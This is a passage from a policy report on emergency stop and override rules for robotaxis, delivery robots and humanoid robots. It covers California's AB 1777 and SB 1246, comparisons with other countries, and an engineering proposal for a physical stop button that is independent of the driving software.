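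Officers already have the power to direct traffic without touching anyone's car, so neither manoeuvre needed a new legal power. The manoeuvres also needed no identity check or remote connection, but they work only if the car detects the obstacle and there is room to place it safely.

Hand signals raise no new legal problem either. Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* (2015) quotes a RAND scenario in which an officer gestures at an approaching self-driving car and it stops while its occupant is looking at a phone. As in an ordinary taxi, the passenger has no say in whether the car stops.

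Remote orders to a particular car need more limits than a request that an operator clear a street, which affects every car there for an obvious public reason. Having one car deliver its passenger to a police station is close to an arrest, so police should need the grounds for an arrest before they ask for it.

Pearl (2022) argues that fully autonomous vehicles could let criminals break the law with very little risk of detection. One of her six possible solutions would widen police powers by requiring users to consent in advance to traffic stops without suspicion. That would be a large change, because the Supreme Court ruled in Delaware v. Prouse (1979) that police can't stop cars at random just to check a licence. Advance consent also seems unnecessary in emergencies, when responders have a specific reason to stop a specific machine.

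Automation may also remove many of the usual reasons for a stop. Woods suggests in *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-Escalation* that driver's licence requirements could disappear and that drunk-driving stops could become unnecessary. The remaining stops would more often concern the passengers, which makes it more important to check the officer's stated reason. *Deprogramming Bias* argues that courts should let drivers of partly automated cars use evidence about the technology to show that a traffic violation was only a pretext for the stop. A robotaxi's logs could show even more directly whether it had run a red light.

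Police may struggle to penalise anyone when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law. In Austin, an officer has to complete a criminal complaint and have a colleague swear to it. Lieutenant William White then has to confirm who owns the car and who legally represents the company before the complaint goes to court. By 2025, the city had issued three such complaints for impeding traffic.

### Who pays if an officer crashes

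An officer who drives a robotaxi in manual mode is its driver in the ordinary sense. If the officer hits a parked car, the company can reasonably say that its system wasn't driving.

State law decides whether the officer's employer pays for damage the officer causes while driving a robotaxi. California's Vehicle Code makes a public body liable for negligent driving by its employees at work in "any motor vehicle", which would include a borrowed robotaxi. The code protects individual employees who are driving authorised emergency vehicles to a call, but a robotaxi is unlikely to qualify. Texas also allows claims over public employees' driving, but makes an exception for emergencies unless the employee acted recklessly or broke the rules for emergency driving. A Texas city could therefore owe nothing for damage that a California city would have to pay for.

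Tesla disclaims responsibility for damage during transport, including damage from the dollies and skates that crews may have to use. A disclaimer in a guide probably wouldn't bind a bystander whose car the crew hit, and it doesn't settle who pays for damage that occurs while an officer is driving.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody at the scene is driving. Suppose an officer says the road behind is clear, a remote employee suggests reversing, and the car backs over a firefighter's foot. The officer gave bad information, the employee relied on it, and the software failed to detect a person. A time-stamped record of the instructions and mode changes would at least show who did what. Before the cars enter service, the city and the operator could also agree on who pays, so that officers don't have to think about insurance during an emergency such as a shooting.

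### Letting anyone stop a machine, but not move it

One way to resolve the conflict over identity is to match the check to the harm that the wrong person could do:

| Action | Who could do it | Likely harm from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one machine and hold it | Anyone beside it | A blocked lane or a stranded passenger |
| Drive it or send it somewhere | A responder whose identity the operator or a dispatcher has confirmed | Theft, or injury to people nearby |
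| Stop or redirect many machines | Authorised dispatchers and operator staff, over a secure channel | Blocked streets across a city |

The main argument for this rule is that the person closest to the danger is often not a responder. A bystander stopped the delivery robot in Jersey City after it hit a cyclist. People can already hold a robotaxi by standing in front of it, and an external button, like the one on Robomart's road vehicle, would let them do so without standing in its path.

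The cases of Fulop and Watson are the best reason to hesitate about a stop button that anyone can press. Their cars could drive away once the attackers moved, but a car with its stop button pressed would have stayed put. Under the ISO rule for emergency stops, remote staff could not have overridden the button. The attackers could have pressed it, left and returned later with others.

A release inside the cabin would deal with much of this. The passenger could reset the stop after staff had checked the cameras and agreed, so someone at the machine would still do the resetting. The release would not help while an attacker was beside the car, but the car wouldn't drive off then anyway. The remaining danger is that the passenger and the cameras might both miss someone lying under the car, as Cruise's system did in 2023. After any detected collision, the release should stay locked until someone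 has looked underneath. Police who want to hold a suspect's car could still chock its wheels.

A passenger can walk away from a stopped car in most places, but not always on a freeway or near a grass fire or floodwater. Waiting for staff to agree to release the car could then be fatal, so the safest design might let the passenger release the stop alone whenever the car has detected no collision. A suspect could use this to escape, but the robotaxi would still follow traffic laws and report its location, so police should be able to find it again.

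Protesters could also press the buttons on dozens of cars in an evening, with less effort than carrying cones. If the cars were empty, staff would have to visit each one or persuade a passer-by to release it, and the blocked streets could delay ambulances. Recording each press on camera and prosecuting repeat offenders would deter some people, though probably not a crowd at 2 a.m. This is a real drawback of the rule, but its size is uncertain. Measuring misuse of the buttons on Japan's delivery robots would be the obvious first step.

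The rule also doesn't resolve San Francisco's most common complaint. A fire crew blocked by an oncoming robotaxi needs it to move, which would still require authorisation. Confirming the crew's identity through dispatch could shorten the wait when the network is up, but when it is down, firefighters would still have to push or tow the robotaxi or take another street.

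## What the law requires of operators

California law now sets time limits for parts of an operator's response when its robotaxi is in a fire crew's way. The legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns, according to the California State Assembly paper. The law's main duties began on July 1, 2026. The DMV's April 2026 rules made those duties permit conditions and added others. A second law, SB 1246, takes effect on July 1, 2028 and covers some of what AB 1777 left out.

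### AB 1777: 30 seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect

AB 1777 applies to manufacturers whose vehicles run without a human operator on board. A company that installs its own driving system in another maker's car also counts as a manufacturer under state law, so the term covers Waymo. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, *California § 38751*, each manufacturer must run a free emergency line whenever its vehicles are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice link that connects a responder beside it to a remote operator within 30 seconds.

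The person who answers must know where the company's vehicles are and what they are doing. That person must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. An answering service that only takes messages would break the law. But if the "or" in the law is read literally, a company could comply with staff who can immobilise a vehicle but can't move it out of a lane. The legislature presumably wanted more, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

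The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, and AB 1777 sets no deadline for moving the car. The limit would have made the 53-minute hold during the San Francisco blackout illegal. It would not have helped on Roanoke Street in 2023, where the car stayed where it was even though Waymo's employee understood the crew's request.

If a vehicle has an override that lets someone at the scene move it, the manufacturer must give police and firefighters access to the override in an emergency and train them to use it. The law doesn't require vehicles to have an override. The clause doesn't cover paramedics, although they can use the emergency line. The law also doesn't specify whether a company may make responders call first, so Waymo's practice of authorising manual mode by phone may well comply.

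A manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofence message. The deadline applies only to issuing the direction, so a car stuck behind a fire hose could stay in the area without the company missing the deadline. Officials can identify the area by street address, intersection or coordinates, although Tesla's plan asks for longitude and latitude. A company may take up to 30 business days to supply the information a city needs to start sending messages, so the city should ask well before it needs to send any.

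Commercial trucks of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the voice link and the override clause, but not from the emergency line or the geofence. The exemption makes little difference for trucks made by Kodiak, Torc and PlusAI, which already have switches that responders can use. But AB 1777 would allow future trucks without such a switch, and these would be harder to stop.

### What the DMV's rules add

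Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) records that the emergency provisions of the California DMV's rules also took effect on July 1. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which covers commercial deployment, requires companies applying for a permit to certify that they meet AB 1777's time limits. These certifications cover only vehicles under 10,001 pounds. For heavy trucks, a separate rule on first responder interaction plans requires the 30-second phone line.

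A weakness of the certification is that companies don't have to renew it regularly, because a deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. A company must still apply to serve a new area, add a vehicle model, change its operating hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. A company growing as fast as Waymo should have to apply often, but one that doesn't make these changes could go years without applying.

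The California DMV's rules for remote assistants are stricter about stopping than AB 1777. An assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there without any action by the automated driving system. During a traffic stop, the assistant may not move the vehicle unless an officer directs it. The DMV applies these rules to testing, and the deployment rules adopt them by reference. Guaranteeing a stop in the current path is right when someone may be under the car. But when an ambulance is behind the car, the responder needs it to move, and the rule on moving has the same "or" as AB 1777.

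Each company must also publish its first responder interaction plan, which must explain how to get the vehicle off the road with or without help from remote staff. The company must review the plan at least yearly and update it after incidents. If it changes its vehicles in a way that affects responders, it must send the DMV and the California Highway Patrol a revised plan before those vehicles operate on public roads.

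The DMV's announcement of the rules describes the geofence more strictly than the rules do. According to the California DMV, vehicles already inside the zone must leave, others may not enter, and violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The adopted text requires the company to issue directions to its fleet within two minutes and keep the avoidance area in place for as long as officials specify, but it sets no deadline for vehicles to leave. The announcement suggests that the DMV may judge companies by what their cars do, but a company contesting a penalty would probably cite the text.

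The biggest change is that the DMV, which could only suspend or revoke a permit before April 2026, can now also cut a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restrictions stay in force in the meantime. In less urgent cases, the DMV must give a deployed operator 30 days' notice.

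Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The DMV may depend on the company to report its own violation. The California State Assembly paper notes that a notice carries no set penalty and that it is unclear how the DMV will respond to one. A human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence.

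### SB 1246: from an emergency steering wheel to a remote command

SB 1246 was originally much stricter. An early Senate analysis describes a requirement that every driverless commercial vehicle have an "emergency steering wheel" that responders could reach. The bill would have given responders "a guaranteed on-site contact within 10 minutes", according to *No Driver, No Oversight?* from Senator Dave Cortese's office. Later Senate amendments changed this to 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The version that the Assembly Committee on Transportation considered in June dropped the steering wheel but still required a control in the vehicle. The table compares these versions with the chaptered text, the law as enacted.

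| Issue | Earlier versions | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Control at the vehicle | Emergency steering wheel, later a control to disable the vehicle and put it in neutral | None required; remote staff must be able to act if the vehicle has no manual controls |
| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes, later 20 minutes in 90% of cases | Immediate dispatch; the DMV will write guidelines on arrival times |
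| Remote staff | One for every three passenger vehicles, later one for every five | Enough to respond immediately; no ratio |
| Who must be in the US | Remote assistants, remote drivers and technicians | Remote drivers only |
| Clearing an obstruction | 5 minutes if the vehicle can drive, 30 if it needs a technician or towing | No general limit; a penalty for some emergencies after 30 minutes |

Responders can't drive commercial vehicles that have no manual controls, such as Zoox's robotaxi, so the company's remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral so that a responder can move it, make it move as the responder directs, or turn it off and keep it stationary. If the vehicle still can't be moved, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow truck. The DMV may not allow the deployment of a vehicle that doesn't comply.

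The word "or" matters more here than in AB 1777. Even Zoox's on-site team cannot currently release the robotaxi's parking brake, so nobody can push it out of the way. If the law requires all three abilities, Zoox will probably have to change its vehicle. If one is enough, the existing design may comply, because remote staff can turn off autonomous mode and hold the vehicle still. The DMV could settle this before 2028 by telling companies which reading it will apply.

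Like the earlier bill, the final law doesn't make clear whether a remote assistant who shifts a vehicle into neutral becomes a remote driver. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, so an assistant abroad who shifted a vehicle into neutral to help a fire crew might break one part of the law while carrying out another. The legislature probably didn't intend this, since it gave the task to "remote assistants or remote drivers".

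All three remote abilities need a working connection. SB 1246 requires companies to secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they expect. But each company estimates that number itself, and the related duty to respond immediately doesn't apply if a wider telecommunications failure has cut off the vehicle. If an earthquake brought down the mobile network, a crew blocked by a vehicle without a steering wheel would have to wait for a technician or tow it. The original steering wheel would still have worked, as long as the vehicle's steering and brakes did.

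Smaller changes should help dispatchers. A manufacturer will have to acknowledge a geofence message within two minutes, so a dispatcher will know whether it arrived. If a shared fault immobilises a "substantial number" of its vehicles in a city, the company must tell the city's dispatchers where they are. An earlier version of this requirement applied to any event that could affect "multiple" vehicles. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that that wording could flood dispatchers with notices about minor incidents.

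### The 30-minute rule

Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that companies will face penalties when a vehicle blocks responders for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official asks the company for a technician, not when the vehicle first gets in the way. If a crew spends ten minutes waving at a car and talking to remote staff before asking for a technician, it would have to wait another 30 minutes before the penalty applied.

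The maximum penalty is then $10,000 per vehicle. A city attorney or county counsel has to bring a civil case, and the money goes to the city or county. The court must consider how serious the obstruction was and whether it was isolated, and may consider causes outside the company's control.

Few of the incidents on record would qualify for the penalty. None of the seven timed cases from San Francisco in 2023 clearly lasted more than 30 minutes, and the Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin was gone in under three minutes. The strongest candidate is the disabled Waymo near Natoma Street during the blackout, which city staff first called about at 5:28 p.m. If they asked for a technician on that call, the penalty would have depended on whether the car was still interfering after 5:58.

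A second penalty, which has no 30-minute threshold, may prove more useful. A company can owe up to $5,000 each time it fails to send a technician immediately when responders request one, or when it learns that a vehicle is blocking traffic or emergency access. Traffic and parking officers can also make the request, so a fire crew doesn't have to stop work to do it.

These amounts are small for a large operator. People had to retrieve at least 63 Waymos during the blackout. If the company had failed to send someone promptly to any of them, it would have owed at most $315,000 under this clause. A DMV order to halve its fleet would probably cost it far more.

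### The case against SB 1246 and the supporters' reply

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents the developers, argued that the bill came too early because AB 1777 and the DMV's rules were about to take effect, and the legislature should first see how they worked. The association told the Assembly Committee on Transportation that the bill had "no equivalence anywhere else in the United States" and overlooked the industry's training of police and firefighters.

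Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a similar argument against an early version of the bill in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. The DMV had taken public comments on three drafts of its rules between April 2025 and February 2026. Reason Foundation considered that process careful and objected to the bill's "rigid mandates".

Supporters replied that the blackout had already shown the existing rules were inadequate. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the bill's sponsor, pointed to more than 1,500 stoppages, blocked fire trucks and the 53-minute call. Cal Cities added in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) that taxpayers should not have to pay for moving stalled vehicles. The group represents California's city governments, which will be able to collect the penalties.

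The opponents had the better case on staffing ratios. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all the vehicles were running, one assistant for every five vehicles would have required 600 assistants, and one for every three would have required 1,000. The Assembly committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to seven each. With only three, they tended to micromanage and mistake normal driving for a problem. But those people watched vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants answer requests, so the research doesn't establish the right ratio for Waymo.

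The committee also thought fixed arrival times were unrealistic in California's traffic, noting that the state had 194,547 police-reported crashes in 2023, any of which could delay a technician. That is a fair objection to penalising every late arrival, but a much weaker one to the 20-minute version, which allowed one in ten arrivals to be late. The guidelines that replaced it may be just as strict, since the DMV must consider the location, the type of emergency and the size of the fleet, but they may also be too loose to enforce.

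The argument for waiting was weakest for vehicles without steering wheels. AB 1777 gives responders access to an override only where one exists, and it does not require companies to send anyone to the scene. More experience with the 30-second phone line would not have fixed either problem. Companies will also have two years of experience with the earlier rules before the final law takes effect, which addresses much of the complaint about timing.

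Federal law may explain why the steering wheel was dropped from the bill. States generally can't set vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones, and the committee warned that some of the bill's provisions might be invalid for that reason. A rule about what remote staff must be able to do is probably easier to defend than one about the vehicle's hardware, although companies may have to change the hardware to comply.

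The Assembly passed the bill by 65 votes to 11, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. Responders gain the right to ask for a technician and, for vehicles without manual controls, a remote employee who can act on their instructions, but they gain no new control that they can operate themselves. Before the signing, David Green of SEIU 721 said the bill "gives first responders the authority they need when every second matters", according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, but that overstates what the law does for a crew at the scene.

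The law also calls for an optional course on driverless vehicles that includes standard procedures for using an override. The course is for law enforcement officers, even though firefighters reported most of San Francisco's early obstructions. The state's police training commission will certify the override training that companies provide.

### Texas, Washington and other countries

Other jurisdictions rely more on a general duty to operate safely, backed by the threat of losing a permit. The table covers commercial vehicles that drive without a person at the controls.

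| Jurisdiction | Who or what must be able to stop the vehicle | How fast | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Remote staff; police and firefighters if the vehicle has an override | Answer in 30 seconds; direct the fleet in two minutes | Permit limits, suspension or revocation; civil penalties from July 2028 |
| Texas | The vehicle's own system | No set time | Limits on the state authorisation, or its loss |
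| Arizona | The vehicle's own system | No set time | An order to stop operating |
| US federal law | Nobody in particular | No set time | Recalls and civil penalties |
| European Union | The vehicle's own system, including at a passenger's request | No set time | Loss of approval, recalls, fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
| Germany | A technical supervisor, as well as the vehicle's own system | Without undue delay | Fines or loss of the operating permit |
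| United Kingdom | Left to detailed rules under the 2024 Act | No time in the Act | Fines; suspension or loss of authorisation |
| Japan | The vehicle's own system, with an appointed supervisor | Immediate action after a crash | Suspension or loss of the permit |
| China | Depends on local rules, often remote or on-board safety staff | Varies | Suspension or loss of local permission |
| UN regulation on automated driving | The vehicle's own system | No set response time for responders | Left to the countries that apply it |

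Texas and Arizona both require driverless vehicles to be able to reach a minimal risk condition and operators to give the state a plan for first responders. Neither state sets a time limit for answering a call. Texas also bars its cities from regulating driverless vehicles, so Austin can log obstructions and file complaints about traffic offences but can't set its own response times. SB 1246 lets California's cities take an operator to court.

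The federal government has no rule about how a driverless vehicle must respond to firefighters. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and in its July 2026 letter it told developers to deal with the problem, but it has not made that demand a standard. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes a bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, that would create federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's authority. National standards would help crews if they required a way for them to stop and move every vehicle. If the standards left that out but barred states from requiring it, crews in California could be worse off.

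Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving comes closest to making a particular person responsible. It requires a technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle's driving function at any time and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly but must act without undue delay when the vehicle signals a problem. If the radio link fails, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The supervisor works for the vehicle's keeper, so a firefighter who needs the vehicle deactivated still has to contact the supervisor first.

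The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require that passengers be able to request a stop, which the vehicle then carries out as safely as it can. California's rules don't require this. It would help a passenger whose robotaxi was heading towards a fire, but not a responder outside an empty vehicle.

Japan has required something like SB 1246's technicians since April 2023. A company running a Level 4 service needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor. After a crash, a supervisor working remotely must immediately alert the fire service and send someone to the scene. So the American industry's claim of "no equivalence" was true only within the United States. However, Japan's driverless services are small, and sending a person to a shuttle on a fixed route is much easier than sending people to hundreds of robotaxis across a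 city.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody on board in charge. The Act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information. The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so the detailed rules could still set a response time.

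A UN working party backed a regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it for a final vote in June. It would require manufacturers to prove through audits, tests and a safety case that their systems drive safely, including when something fails. Many countries base vehicle approvals on UN regulations, so this is the most promising place to require a common light or stop control. The United States doesn't use UN approvals, so its robotaxis could still differ.

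### Enforcement so far

According to the California State Assembly paper, the California DMV had used its powers against only two companies by June 2026, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The DMV took away the company's permit and later let it return with a safety driver. Neither case was about blocking an emergency crew. When Cruise's cars blocked a crew in August 2023, the company agreed to cut its fleet without a formal order.

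Cruise also faced penalties for giving regulators incomplete or false information about the October 2023 crash. In 2024, the CPUC penalised it $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million, and Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine to resolve a federal criminal case. Regulators found it easier to prove that Cruise had left information out of a report than to penalise the car's behaviour, partly because no rule at the time specified what a car should do after hitting someone.

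After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new Level 4 licences for the whole industry. Arizona's best-known action applied only to Uber, whose testing the governor suspended in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

No penalty or permit restriction under AB 1777 appears to be public yet. This may be because companies are meeting the 30-second limit, or because nobody is checking. A dispatch centre could check compliance from its own phone records, which show how long operators took to answer each call.

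## What a physical stop guarantee should contain

A physical stop guarantee would promise that one human action brings the machine to a defined safe state within a defined distance, whatever its driving software is doing. Someone standing in front of a robotaxi needs to know that it will stop, and phone records can only show how quickly an operator answered. No jurisdiction seems to require all of this yet, but many of the individual requirements exist, mostly in factory standards and in Japan's rules for delivery robots.

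### The elements and who already requires them

The best template is ISO 13850, the factory emergency-stop standard (ISO, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function*, 2015). ISO 10218-1, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, is also useful because it covers unexpected start-ups and how a robot indicates its status, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*. But the standard excludes service robots that the public can reach, so it doesn't help a pedestrian tell whether a delivery robot is off.

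| Element | Already required somewhere | Proposal for machines in public |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | Anyone at the button (ISO 13850); Japan's delivery robots need one that people can reach from front and rear | Anyone beside the machine |
| How fast it acts | No set time | Slowing begins within half a second |
| Safe state | A stop that creates no additional hazards (ISO 13850) | A stated end position for each type of machine, with the drive power off |
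| How long it holds | Until someone resets it by hand (ISO 13850) | The same, if a person triggered it |
| Without a network | Germany requires a car that loses its radio link to reach a minimal risk condition | The button works with no connection at all |
| How the machine shows it | Status indication on industrial robots | An outside light that comes on only when the drive power is off |
| Who can release it | Someone at the button (ISO 13850) | The same, or a passenger inside if there has been no collision |
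| Independence from the driving software | California requires it for stops by remote staff | Required for every stop |

The button should stop only the machine it is on, which matters when two delivery robots are side by side and one has run over somebody's foot. ISO calls the equipment that a button controls the button's "span of control". A raised collar around the button would keep a passing shoulder or shopping bag from pressing it.

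How long a stop should last depends on what caused it. The rule should be looser for a machine that stopped because it lost its connection than for one that a person stopped. The disconnected machine should be allowed to move again once the connection returns and it has checked its surroundings. Otherwise, one network failure could leave hundreds of cars stopped across a city until someone visited each one.

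Responders also need to be able to tell from outside that the vehicle is disabled. In Motional's robotaxi, an icon disappears from the main display when autonomous mode turns off, so a responder has to see the screen, and a broken screen could also show no icon. An outside light like Kodiak's immobilisation beacons is better. Engineers should connect it to the switch that cuts the drive power, so that a software error can't turn it on while the motors are live.

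ISO 13850 leaves a possible loophole for humanoid robots. It exempts machines "where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk", and the maker of a robot that falls over when it stops could argue that the exemption applies. A standard for a particular type of machine also takes precedence over ISO 13850, so the committee writing the standard for balancing robots could close or widen the loophole.

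If the draft UN regulation on automated driving is adopted, a later amendment could add a guaranteed stop control for road vehicles. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

### How far a machine travels before it stops

The time limit for a stop should come from the distance the machine can safely travel. During the delay *t* between the human action and the first braking, the machine continues at its speed *v* and covers a distance of *vt*. It then slows at a steady rate *a*. This takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The total distance is:

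*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car at 25 mph covers about 11.2 metres per second. With a half-second delay and firm braking at 5 m/s², it travels 5.6 metres before the brakes act and 12.5 metres while braking, or about 18 metres in all. The table shows how a longer delay changes the stopping distance. The walking robot's figures are based on an assumed braking rate of 1.5 m/s², which brings it to rest in one second.

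| Delay | Car at 25 mph | Car creeping at 3 mph | Robot walking at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 18 m | 0.9 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 second | 24 m | 1.5 m | 2.3 m |
| 2 seconds | 35 m | 2.9 m | 3.8 m |
| 5 seconds | 68 m | 6.9 m | 8.3 m |
| 30 seconds | 348 m | 40 m | 46 m |

Rearranging the formula gives the longest acceptable delay, *t* = (*d* − *v*²/(2*a*))/*v*. If a firefighter is 20 metres in front of the car at 25 mph, the brakes have to act within 0.67 seconds. If the firefighter is 12 metres away, the car can't stop in time even if the brakes act immediately, because braking alone takes 12.5 metres.

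California gives an operator thirty seconds to answer the phone. The car could travel about a third of a kilometre in that time, so a call can help to hold or move a car that has already stopped but is too slow to stop a moving one.

Nobody can press a button on the outside of a car doing 25 mph, so the creeping-car column matters most for that design. At 3 mph, the car needs less than 20 centimetres to brake, and the rest of the stopping distance comes from the delay before braking starts. With a two-second delay, the car would roll nearly three metres, far enough to run over someone lying in front of it. A half-second delay would keep the distance under a metre.

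A walking robot's stopping time is harder to calculate because the robot can't always brake at the same rate. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a factory cell they built at Siemens around a Unitree G1 humanoid. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone stepping through, triggered the stop. Sensing and sending the signal took up to about 0.12 seconds, and the robot needed another 0.3 to 1 second to come to a standstill. The researchers put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. If the wireless link took the full 0.192 seconds it is permitted, the total would be closer to 1.3 seconds.

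The standard for placing light curtains assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop, a person could cover 1.8 metres in that time, so the curtain has to be at least that far from the robot. If the robot is also walking towards the person at 1.5 metres per second, the gap closes by 3.4 metres. A robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but has to finish its step first if one foot is in the air, so makers should measure the stopping time at the worst point in the stride.

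### Keeping the stop separate from the learned controller

Many of these machines drive or walk using a learned controller, software that gets its behaviour from training instead of rules an engineer wrote. A learned controller may not carry out a stop command, so the stop signal needs its own route to the brakes and motors.

Factories already have such a route. In a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, a safety-rated computer checks the signals from the button and then opens two contactors, either of which can cut the motors' power. Planning software is not part of this chain, so its outputs cannot keep the motors on. Engineers can also calculate the chain's rate of dangerous failure, which is about seven per billion hours.

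A car needs more than a power switch, because cutting the power while it was moving would leave it rolling. A separate safety controller could sit between the planning software and the brakes, steering and motor. In normal driving, it would pass the planner's commands through. After a stop signal, it would brake at a preset rate, steer along the path the car was already following and block any command to accelerate. Once the car had stopped, it would set the parking brake and cut the drive power. The controller's program could be short enough for engineers to check exhaustively, which is impossible for a large learned model.

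California's testing rules already require this independence for stops by remote staff. Extending that rule to a button on the car would be a fairly modest change. Tesla's remote driving is a poor model for a stop because the automated driving system has to grant access first.

After the San Francisco blackout, Smith suggested that Waymo's cars might have rejected everything their remote assistants recommended. It makes sense for a car to check a suggested path against its sensors, but it should not be able to reject a stop command.

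A separate controller has little information about the car's surroundings, so it can't choose a good place to stop. A fault in it could also brake the car for no reason, though duplicate signals would make this rarer. The poor choice of stopping place is harder to fix and causes most of the difficult cases below.

A humanoid can fall if its power is cut, so stopping it safely still depends on the software that keeps it balanced. Ding and colleagues put an industrial controller on a humanoid to receive the stop signal, but the controller had to rely on the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill, and that software ran on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. They call this problem the "fail-passive gap" because the established methods for certifying a stop assume that a machine is safe once its power is off.

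The Siemens team cut the robot's connection in four ways, three times each. Every time, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but 12 successful stops by one robot in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres can't show that failures are anywhere near as rare as they are with contactors.

Other researchers are trying to predict whether a humanoid can stop without falling. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained monitor that can trigger a stop before the robot reaches a position from which stopping would fail. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) combines two estimates of whether the robot can stop safely with a learned stopping program. If either estimate is unfavourable, the robot falls with its joints resisting movement to damp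 the fall.

The stopping program kept a simulated G1 upright in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts, starting from a wide range of human movements. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped between 2 and 3. On a real G1, the team tried five movement sequences 30 times each. The three easiest led to between one and three apparent falls each, the second-hardest failed about half the time, and the hardest led to 28 falls. In a separate simulation, the two estimates together wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that then failed.

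These monitors are learned too, so they can't provide the independent part of the guarantee. But the results support a simple speed limit. A humanoid that never exceeds 2 metres per second in public should be much easier to stop, and a separate controller can cap the speed that the rest of the software requests. For now, a maker could probably guarantee only that cap and a power cut after a fixed time, with a warning to keep clear in case the robot falls.

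The average humanoid weighs 66 kilograms, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), so one that falls when its power is cut could trap a small child or an older person underneath. Prather and Keller note that some humanoids have wheeled bases instead of legs. If such a base stays upright without power, an ordinary factory-style stop would work, which is a strong reason to prefer wheels in a crowd.

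### On rail tracks

On January 7, 2026, a Waymo reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and stopped as a train approached. Its passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train, according to AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Entered Phoenix Light-Rail Tracks, Prompting Passenger to Exit*.

Another Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego in November. AI Incident Database's *Light-rail systems* reports that the car backed through a lowered crossing gate, bending it and forcing a waiting driver to reverse. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* reports no collision with a train. Backing through the gate was probably the right choice, because a stop that held the car on the tracks could have been disastrous.

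A safety controller could move the car off the tracks before stopping it. ISO 13850 does not rule this out, since an emergency stop may also start other functions, such as reversing. But the controller would need to know exactly where the car was, and the person pressing the button might be trying to save someone under the wheels.

It seems safer for the button to stop the car everywhere, even on rail tracks, and for other rules to reduce the risk of the car getting stranded there. A car shouldn't enter a crossing unless it has room to leave on the far side. If it loses its connection or develops a minor fault while crossing, it should clear the tracks before it stops. A manual brake release would also let people push a stopped car off the tracks, as they can with Robomart's delivery vehicle.

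### With a passenger near a fire

A stop must not trap the passenger. In an electric robotaxi, the button should therefore cut the drive power but leave the low-voltage supply on, so that the doors and the voice link keep working.

Getting out is enough for a passenger who can walk to safety, but someone who uses a wheelchair, or who is on a freeway beside a grass fire, may need the car to move. Waymo's January 2026 passenger safety plan describes an on-screen prompt for riders who need urgent help. Reaching the company's staff didn't free the car near Redwood City, though, and a police officer had to drive it out.

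Releasing the stop from inside would only return control to the same software, so responders also need a way to drive or tow the car without that software.

### A humanoid carrying a load

Under the 2025 rules for industrial robots, a normal stop should not make a robot accidentally drop its load, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. A humanoid holding a heavy box over a patient should likewise keep its grip when stopped. But a robot hand that stays closed without power can trap someone's wrist, so it also needs a manual release.

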